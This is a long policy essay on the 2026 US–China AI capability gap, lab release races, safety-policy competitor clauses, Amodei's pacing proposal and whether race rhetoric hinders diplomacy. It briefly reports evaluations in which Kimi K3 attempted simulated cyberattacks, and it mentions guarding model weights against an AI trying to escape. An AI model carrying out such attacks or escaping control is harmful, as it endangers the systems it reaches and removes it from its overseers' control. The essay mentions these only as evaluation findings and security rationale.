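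Other organizations report the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it look smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% by October. A percentage is hard to convert into time unless the reader knows how hard the last few points are to gain. On the mathematics contests, a model eight months behind scored almost as well as the leader because nearly all the models were close to 100%.

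### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that the gap might have closed. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi beat both models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had "caught up in frontier AI" and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap was obsolete (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

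The claim holds for coding but not for AI in general. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity or long documents. Kimi was only about a month and a half behind on the popular Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent work and short coding problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi's preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

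Kimi was weakest in cybersecurity, the field that worries governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did about 20 times.

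All these measurements show how long ago the American frontier was where the Chinese one is now. A company choosing a release date needs to know how long a Chinese lab will take to match its new model, which can be longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scaling01 estimated nearly nine months if Moonshot or its Chinese competitor Zhipu stayed on its own trend, and 11 months on the trend for Chinese models as a whole. If these extrapolations are right, the example's seven months is a little too short for Lab C.

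In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other things. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, was more impressed by how many labs China has, counting three frontier champions in America and a changing group of dozens in China. This matters to the nearest-rival argument because one of so many labs may get unusually close even if the average Chinese lab does not.

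### How close the American labs are

The gaps between the leading American labs are much smaller. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's index. Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

Google trails by three points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which would put Google about two and a half months behind. But Epoch AI also found in May that eight points corresponded to four months, which would put Google only a month and a half behind. The scores are uncertain by several points, which makes them too uncertain to establish who is ahead.

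OpenAI and Anthropic also lead in different fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found Anthropic's Fable 5.1 three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the two companies' newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index again in November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark but found it weak at software engineering. A company that sells mainly to programmers might therefore worry about a different rival than one that sells to scientists.

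Google fits the example less well. In July, scaling01 found that it trailed the Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index, so for part of the summer Moonshot was arguably a closer rival to OpenAI than Google was. Google recovered in October.

An American lab can also be well ahead of the industry trend in one field but only slightly ahead of another American lab. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month and came within three points of it on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

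### The "code red"

On December 1, 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The memo was a response to Google, which had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier. PPC Land (2025) reported that OpenAI postponed advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Goldman (2025) wrote in Fortune that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years before.

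Epoch dates the release of DeepSeek's V3.2 model to the day of Altman's memo. V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Reports of the memo attribute the pressure on OpenAI to Google, its American competitor, rather than to DeepSeek.

The memo is good evidence of which rival could change OpenAI's priorities within days, but weaker evidence about release dates. Although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, training a model takes far longer, so the memo could have affected only the last steps. The press accounts do not show that OpenAI cut any safety testing.

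American launches often come close together. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 followed two days later. That autumn, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out within 12 days. The companies seem to be reacting to each other, though they release so many models that some launches will coincide by chance. Kimi K3 came out a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly in response to OpenAI, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) notes that it also came just before China's main AI conference.

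### Clauses about competitors in safety policies

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

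Anthropic's first policy, which was stricter, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It separates Anthropic's plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, from stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

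OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, while Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In either case, a careless rival could leave the public with less protection.

Both companies' clauses can apply to a rival of any nationality, and it doesn't have to be the nearest rival. This limits the argument from release dates. A lab six months behind can hardly change when OpenAI releases a model, but if the lab's model is dangerous enough, it could give OpenAI a reason to weaken its own safeguards. Kimi K3 shows how this might happen. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on the simulated company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October another Chinese open-weight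 model, GLM-5.3, could turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

The clauses show that executives expect competitors to affect their safety decisions. They aren't evidence that either company has released a model with weaker safeguards because of a Chinese or American competitor.

### DeepSeek R1 and cheap models

DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, is the clearest case of a Chinese lab influencing American companies. It rivaled OpenAI's o1 at what Epoch estimates was about one thirtieth of the cost, and Gul puts the fall in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. A week after the release, Altman posted that R1 was impressive, that having a new competitor was invigorating, and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Meta reportedly set up its "war rooms" to study R1, and Amodei responded with his essay on export controls.

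Altman's post indicates that Chinese rivals, and not only American ones, affect release dates. It is less clear which dates he changed. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on January 31, but that was roughly on schedule, because Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks.

R1 was also an unusually close competitor. It came within about three points of o1 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI had released o1 only five weeks earlier. American companies reacted to DeepSeek when it was both close and cheap, as expected from the example. OpenAI reacted much less visibly to V3.2 that December, when DeepSeek was further behind.

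Price competition has lasted longer than the shock over R1. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios in July 2026 that American labs were "clearly worried" about Kimi. He reasoned that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models. Mozilla promotes open software, so Krikorian isn't a neutral observer, but his inference is sensible for the companies that did lobby.

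But Chinese models have a smaller price advantage over American models of similar ability. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A customer who doesn't need the best model can therefore stay with OpenAI and pay a similar price. Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3, which is more expensive than earlier Chinese open models, to usually lose to the best closed models.

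The sums also differ greatly. NDTV reported that one Chinese startup, apparently Moonshot, had revenue of around $300 million a year in June 2026, up from $200 million in April. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But Moonshot's revenue understates the competitive pressure on American companies, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

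Cheap followers may also have a slower effect that the example doesn't capture. If a Chinese lab offers a nearly equal model within four to eight months, an American company can charge a premium only until then, and it will want its next model ready by that time. That would make China one cause of the exhausting cycle of releases that Doctorow describes, though another American lab usually ends the premium sooner.

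### Release calendars and lost customers

The companies' own records could show which rival matters most, especially release calendars that record when planned dates changed and messages from the days before each change. If OpenAI or Anthropic usually moved its dates after hearing about the other's plans or Google's, the nearest-rival argument would be right. It would be doubtful if R1 or Kimi K3 had caused comparable changes when no American launch was near.

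The schedules for safety tests matter as much as the release dates. A company can keep its release date while cutting two weeks of safety testing, and only the original schedule would show the cut. Sales teams usually ask departing customers where they are going, so their reports would show how many left for Kimi or DeepSeek and how many for another American company. Internal documents on price cuts would show whose prices the company was trying to match.

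Executives' written statements about their motives would be harder to interpret. A manager who wants more chips may cite China because the argument persuades the board, as it does Washington, and someone who fears China may never mention it in a meeting about a product launch. Changed dates and shortened tests are better evidence because the company has to give something up to make those changes.

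July 2026 would be a good month to examine. In scaling01's view, OpenAI and Anthropic were then holding back stronger models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, partly because of legal uncertainty. If either company moved its release forward because of Kimi K3, the change should appear in that model's release calendar. The consumers' lawsuit over the slowdown may make some of these records public.

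## Whether slowing American companies would give China the lead

An American developer that slows down alone mainly risks losing customers to another American developer. If they all slowed together, that risk would shrink, and the main concern would be Chinese competitors. Amodei wrote in a September 2026 essay that AI development in democracies can therefore slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if it slowed by more. Bauschard calls this limit "The China Clause".

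Amodei had accepted the reasoning behind this limit by February 2025. In an interview with ChinaTalk that month, he raised a common argument against AI safety laws, that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down, and called it "absolutely correct". The 2026 rule treats the lead as a limited amount of time that developers can use to work on safety.

### Spending a lead

Suppose American labs working at full speed would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months. The table shows how much they could slow down if Chinese labs would get there either six or 18 months later.

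| | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs arrive | Month 18 | Month 30 |
| Slowest average speed for American labs | 67% of full speed | 40% of full speed |
| Extra time for safety work | 6 months | 18 months |
| Extra time if American labs stay 3 months ahead | 3 months | 15 months |

The last row matters because American labs that used up their whole lead by slowing down would end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns about. To stay three months ahead, they would need to keep half of a six-month lead but only a sixth of an 18-month lead.

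Amodei hopes that pacing will provide "an extra year or two". A lead of 18 months would cover one year but not two, and a lead of six months would cover neither. Most current estimates put the lead at between four and eight months. Once American developers have used up their lead, they can't slow down further without falling behind, unless China slows down too.

### Why the budget is uncertain

Applying the rule requires a reliable measurement of the lead. If American developers think they are eight months ahead and slow down by that much, but their lead is actually four months, they will end up four months behind. The lead also differs between fields, so a government that applied the rule would have to decide which fields to count.

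An American slowdown could also slow Chinese labs, because they learn from American models and would have less to copy. If a six-month American slowdown held Chinese labs back by two months, the lead would shrink by four months, not the six that simple arithmetic suggests. Nobody knows how large this effect is, so it is prudent not to count on it.

A long lead might also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. If so, an 18-month lead could allow more time for safety work but also make a conflict more likely.

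Finally, American labs have to keep their lead while they slow down. Amodei wants stricter export controls, more action against smuggling and better security for models. In *AI: Between Two Monsters*, a commentary for the conservative Patriot Post, Douglas (2026) objects that smugglers will get chips through anyway, that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and that China can steal the models. The November rule on remote access has since made renting harder. Theft is the most serious of these problems because a stolen model could wipe out even a long lead in model quality at once.

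### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander argued in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that many safety rules would barely reduce America's lead over China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares the cost of the laws then under debate with America's advantage in compute, which Alexander put at about tenfold and considered worth a lead of one to two years.

The best-known laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, covered the largest developers. Alexander described them as requiring companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. He estimated that the testing would cost $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would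 add at most 0.1% to that cost.

People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real cost to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training cost 2% more, an American model that would have had ten times as much compute as China's best would have about 9.8 times as much.

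Alexander doesn't convert this loss into time, but his figures allow it. If tenfold compute is worth one to two years, and equal multiplications of compute add equal amounts of time, a 2% loss shortens the lead by three to six days. By the same calculation, large chip sales to China, which he thought could cut the advantage to about twofold, would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. He therefore criticized people such as David Sacks who opposed safety rules because of the race with China but supported chip sales. Any benefit from Sacks's platform strategy would take years to arrive.

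Alexander's estimate of compute has held up fairly well. Colin Kahl's 2026 figures imply an American advantage of about seven to one, and the H200 sales that President Trump approved stopped before they could reduce it to two to one. But Chinese models are only months behind, whereas Alexander expected such an advantage to put them one to two years behind. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation. The smaller gap still doesn't justify opposing rules that place only a small burden on companies, because if tenfold compute is worth only six months, losing 2% of compute would set American companies back by less than two days.

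His guess about training costs looks high, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But even if a training run cost $2.5 billion, the tests would add only 1% to that.

The argument applies much less well to the proposals of late 2026. Alexander was counting the cost of tests and paperwork, but these proposals include waiting periods and speed limits, which are meant to cause delay. He wrote that once safety rules were strong enough to slow American AI substantially, the threat from China would be a relevant objection. He thought that might happen in the 2030s, when China had solved its chip shortage. He also imagined ten rules that each added 10% to training costs. Together they would double the cost, which by his figures would shorten the American lead by four to seven months, about as much as the entire gap in 2026.

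Some rules could lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and protection against an AI that tries to escape also helps against Chinese spies. Alexander worried more about laws such as Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to check it for discrimination every year. China hopes to win by using AI throughout its economy, so he thought burdens on users would help China more than burdens on a few rich developers.

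### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, from that month to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, CyberScoop).

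The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research and development continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the figure comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with the help of the company's existing AI, which is probably why they lose so little time.

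Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It covers only the effect on capabilities, not any gains in security and alignment or the effect of Anthropic's other measures. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which might slow it more than postponing the run. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, even two to three days would be too high. The outside evaluators who have begun working with Anthropic may be able to find out.

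As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

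| What is delayed | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Some of these delays are longer than the wait itself because the wait applies to each new model in turn. Over several models, the delays add up to less than one might expect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland says they are highly uncertain.

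If every American developer waited 60 days and no Chinese developer did, superintelligence would arrive about four months later in the United States. A six-month lead, if it lasted until then, would shrink to two months. The proposed law would therefore fit within Amodei's limit, but with little room for error in measuring the lead. Gould and Bostock point out that it wouldn't provide the year or two he hopes for.

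### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Winning would help if the main danger is what Beijing might do with AI, but much less if an American lab lost control of its own system.

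House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He added that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress hurried to regulate AI, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies considered the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was too divided to act.

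Amodei hadn't asked for a moratorium, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His rule also implies, as Johnson believes, that an open-ended American halt would let China overtake the United States. They disagree about a limited slowdown, and Johnson didn't estimate in his remarks how long one could last before China caught up.

In August, Douglas reports, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could seriously endanger the country's leadership. A one-month delay would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, but it wouldn't put China ahead. The best argument for his concern is that a lost lead may be hard to win back if AI speeds up its own development. Douglas adds that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Amodei's limit reduces this risk because the United States would stop holding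 back before it had used up its lead, but the limit works only if someone notices in time that China is catching up.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by making the open-weight models everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy reads the plan as requiring that someone can always withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded it.

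By the logic of Amodei's rule, the United States has no lead in open-weight models that would allow it to slow down. This is a strong objection to any pacing law that covers all open models, but a weaker one if the law covers only the most capable. On superintelligence, Leavy's objection depends on the length of the lead, because a slowdown shorter than the lead would still leave the United States first.

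### Critics who want a longer slowdown

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to restrain China. He objects that Anthropic takes so few of those precautions. He calls the safety standard Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company's strategy makes sense only if competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

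In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day wait. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei's rule is close to this fallback plan. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American companies can't make AI safe just by using their lead over China to slow down.

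### Why one company doesn't slow down

Fear of China can explain why an executive would oppose a long slowdown by the whole American industry, since the executive may think the American lead is shorter than it looks or want to keep most of it in reserve. But that fear doesn't explain well why a single company doesn't slow down further. If Anthropic waited three months and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic could fall well behind OpenAI, but the American lead would hardly change because OpenAI would still be ahead of China.

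Amodei's explanation of the six-week delay fits this. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but it could be most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

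American companies could use more of the country's lead over China if they slowed down together, but antitrust law may prevent them from agreeing to do so, and each would need to know that the others were keeping their promises. Speaker Johnson said he wanted technology companies to take charge of making AI safer. They can do that with tests that delay them by a few days, but a delay of several months is much harder for them to arrange without a law that also binds their American competitors.

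## Whether race language makes agreement with China harder

American developers can't slow down for longer than their lead over China unless Chinese developers do too, which would take some kind of agreement between the two governments. Several writers argue that American talk of a race makes an agreement less likely and may even start the race it describes.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper on the rhetoric of the AI race, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a race for global dominance is largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He considers the fiction dangerous because people may act on it until it comes true.

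In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an essay for the magazine Palladium, Werner (2024) explained how race language could make agreement with China harder. American companies aim their warnings about China at officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders can read them too. The table divides the argument into five steps.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Americans announce that whoever leads in AI will dominate | Well documented, including in the AI Action Plan |
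| Chinese officials notice | Documented: two ministries answered Amodei's September 2026 essay within two days |
| Chinese leaders believe it and decide that falling behind is intolerable | Conjecture |
| China races to catch up, or tries to stop the American effort | Clear for chips, but not for AGI |
| Americans take this as proof and speed up | Partial: they do cite Chinese progress as a reason to deregulate |

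As evidence for the last step, Transformer quotes David Sacks, who said DeepSeek's R1 showed that President Trump had been right to cancel the Biden administration's executive order on AI. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek built R1 in response to American talk of a race.

The third step matters most, and Werner states it only as a conditional, describing what would follow "if Chinese leadership were to accept the premise". It is also hard to check. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. China's published plans concentrate on adoption and give little sign that its leaders have accepted the premise.

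Other writers have repeated the prophecy more than they have tested it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, but cites only Werner's essay for this. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, a contributor to the anthology and DeepMind's first global head of policy, is quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* as saying that the framing "fosters nationalism" and distracts people from using AI on shared problems.

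There is also some tension between Ó hÉigeartaigh's two main claims, that China isn't racing to AGI and that American talk could make it start. Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017, so if China still isn't racing to AGI, the talk hasn't yet had the predicted effect. A plausible but speculative reply is that Chinese leaders had little reason to believe grand claims about AI when the technology was weak, and that the same claims may worry them much more now.

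### Words or chip controls

Werner's examples of Chinese retaliation are restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. Werner presents both as responses to American export controls, so they are better evidence of how China reacts to American policy than of how it reacts to American rhetoric.

The historical comparison has the same limitation. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that hostile moves tend to provoke rivals, citing the Manhattan Project and the space race. But the Soviet Union was responding to a bomb that the United States had built and used, which is a much stronger provocation than a newspaper advertisement about winning an "AI War".

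The argument is more convincing if the language works indirectly. Talk of a race helps to persuade Washington to restrict China, and Beijing then responds. In their review of the literature on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics making a similar argument about a self-reinforcing military build-up. But China began its largest chip programs years before the American restrictions, so the restrictions can explain only part of its effort.

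In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, name other American decisions that made cooperation harder. The United States left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organizations it names. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also blame the winner-takes-all story. If Washington dropped the story but kept these policies, Beijing would still have most of its current complaints.

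### Disagreement about the stakes

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* also argues that agreement could be difficult even if China doesn't start racing. Some officials expect superintelligence and lasting dominance, while others see AI as an important but fairly normal technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this difference is likely to undermine international agreements, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision makers had had very different ideas of what the weapons could do.

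Differing views of AI create a practical problem for negotiators. An American who fears an intelligence explosion might want to limit the training of the largest models, but a Chinese official who thinks of AI as something like electricity may see this only as a request to give up economic growth.

If Chinese leaders came to share the American view of the stakes, they would have more reason to race but also more reason to accept limits. The November essay in *Qiushi* cited the prospect of an intelligence explosion as a reason for international cooperation. So warnings about superintelligence won't necessarily have the effect Werner fears. It probably matters whether Americans describe superintelligence as a danger to everyone or as a prize they intend to win.

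### What people in China have said

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Samm Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" and said it made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

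This is one unnamed person's remark, which Sacks passed on to Transformer, but it describes a harm that is more modest than the prophecy and easier to believe. Even if Chinese leaders never start a race for AGI, their colleagues who favor caution could lose some arguments, much as American supporters of regulation do when an opponent mentions China.

American supporters of cooperation have faced the same problem. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

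At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan on AI governance, calling for global solidarity to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to The Wire China. The American plan may have weakened the advocates of guardrails, but the premier still publicly took up part of their case.

Amodei's September essay called for slower AI development and eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, but also for tighter controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan noted that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

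When asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. This is an official statement that hostile language makes agreement harder, but a government that wants its rival to stop complaining would say so whether or not it was true.

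Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, carried the ministries' remarks and interviewed Chinese analysts. Its articles are good evidence of the position Beijing wants to present, but not of its reasons for holding it. One analyst, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation with China while trying to widen the American lead over it. A month earlier, the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) had made much the same complaint in America, calling it incoherent to want global limits that require China's help while denying China chips.

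Most of these objections concern what Amodei wants Washington to do. Beijing would probably have disliked his chip controls just as much if he had never mentioned a race. But two of the analysts addressed how Americans describe AI. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen (2026) that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder for the major powers to agree on common rules (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

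In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, was also suspicious of the slowdown itself, calling it an attempt by the leading companies to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. If Chinese negotiators agree with him, they may reject even a sensible safety proposal because an American company made it. But people can doubt the companies' motives without having been offended by race language. The newspaper could also quote David Sacks, who had accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture".

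### Talks during the race

The two governments began talking about AI while Americans were constantly using race language, which is the best evidence against the claim that such language makes agreement harder. In May 2026, during the week of President Trump's summit in China, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a global system of AI governance in which countries "including China" could participate. Fourteen months earlier, he had warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to establish a protocol on AI safety.

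Lehane's proposal shows that a company can describe AI development as a race with China and still want China to take part in talks. It is weaker evidence about Beijing's position, since he was speaking to reporters in Washington and China had agreed to nothing.

The events of September are more informative. President Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese ministries attacked Amodei's essay. Within two weeks, the two governments had held their first AI dialogue and agreed to hold another by November, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

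The United States and China gave their dialogue on AI different names in the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the president's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The texts otherwise nearly match, and both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

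The presidents still spoke differently about AI. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They confirmed they would meet twice more before the end of the year.

These talks show that race language doesn't make agreement impossible. It may still make agreement harder, but nobody knows what the governments would have agreed to if Americans had spoken differently. The talks also haven't required much of either side. An incident channel doesn't slow anyone's research, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* describes the September summit as "short on breakthroughs".

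Countries have cooperated on safety while remaining rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each country had an interest in preventing the other's accidents. A limit on AI capability would be much harder to negotiate, because each government would have to give up something valuable and trust that the other had done the same. If race language does serious damage, it will probably be in negotiations over such a limit.

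### Does a lead bring Beijing to the table?

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view from Ó hÉigeartaigh. In the optimistic scenario of its *2028* paper, a lead of 12 to 24 months gives Washington leverage to seek China's cooperation on AI safety. Bessent similarly told CNBC in May that a safety protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead.

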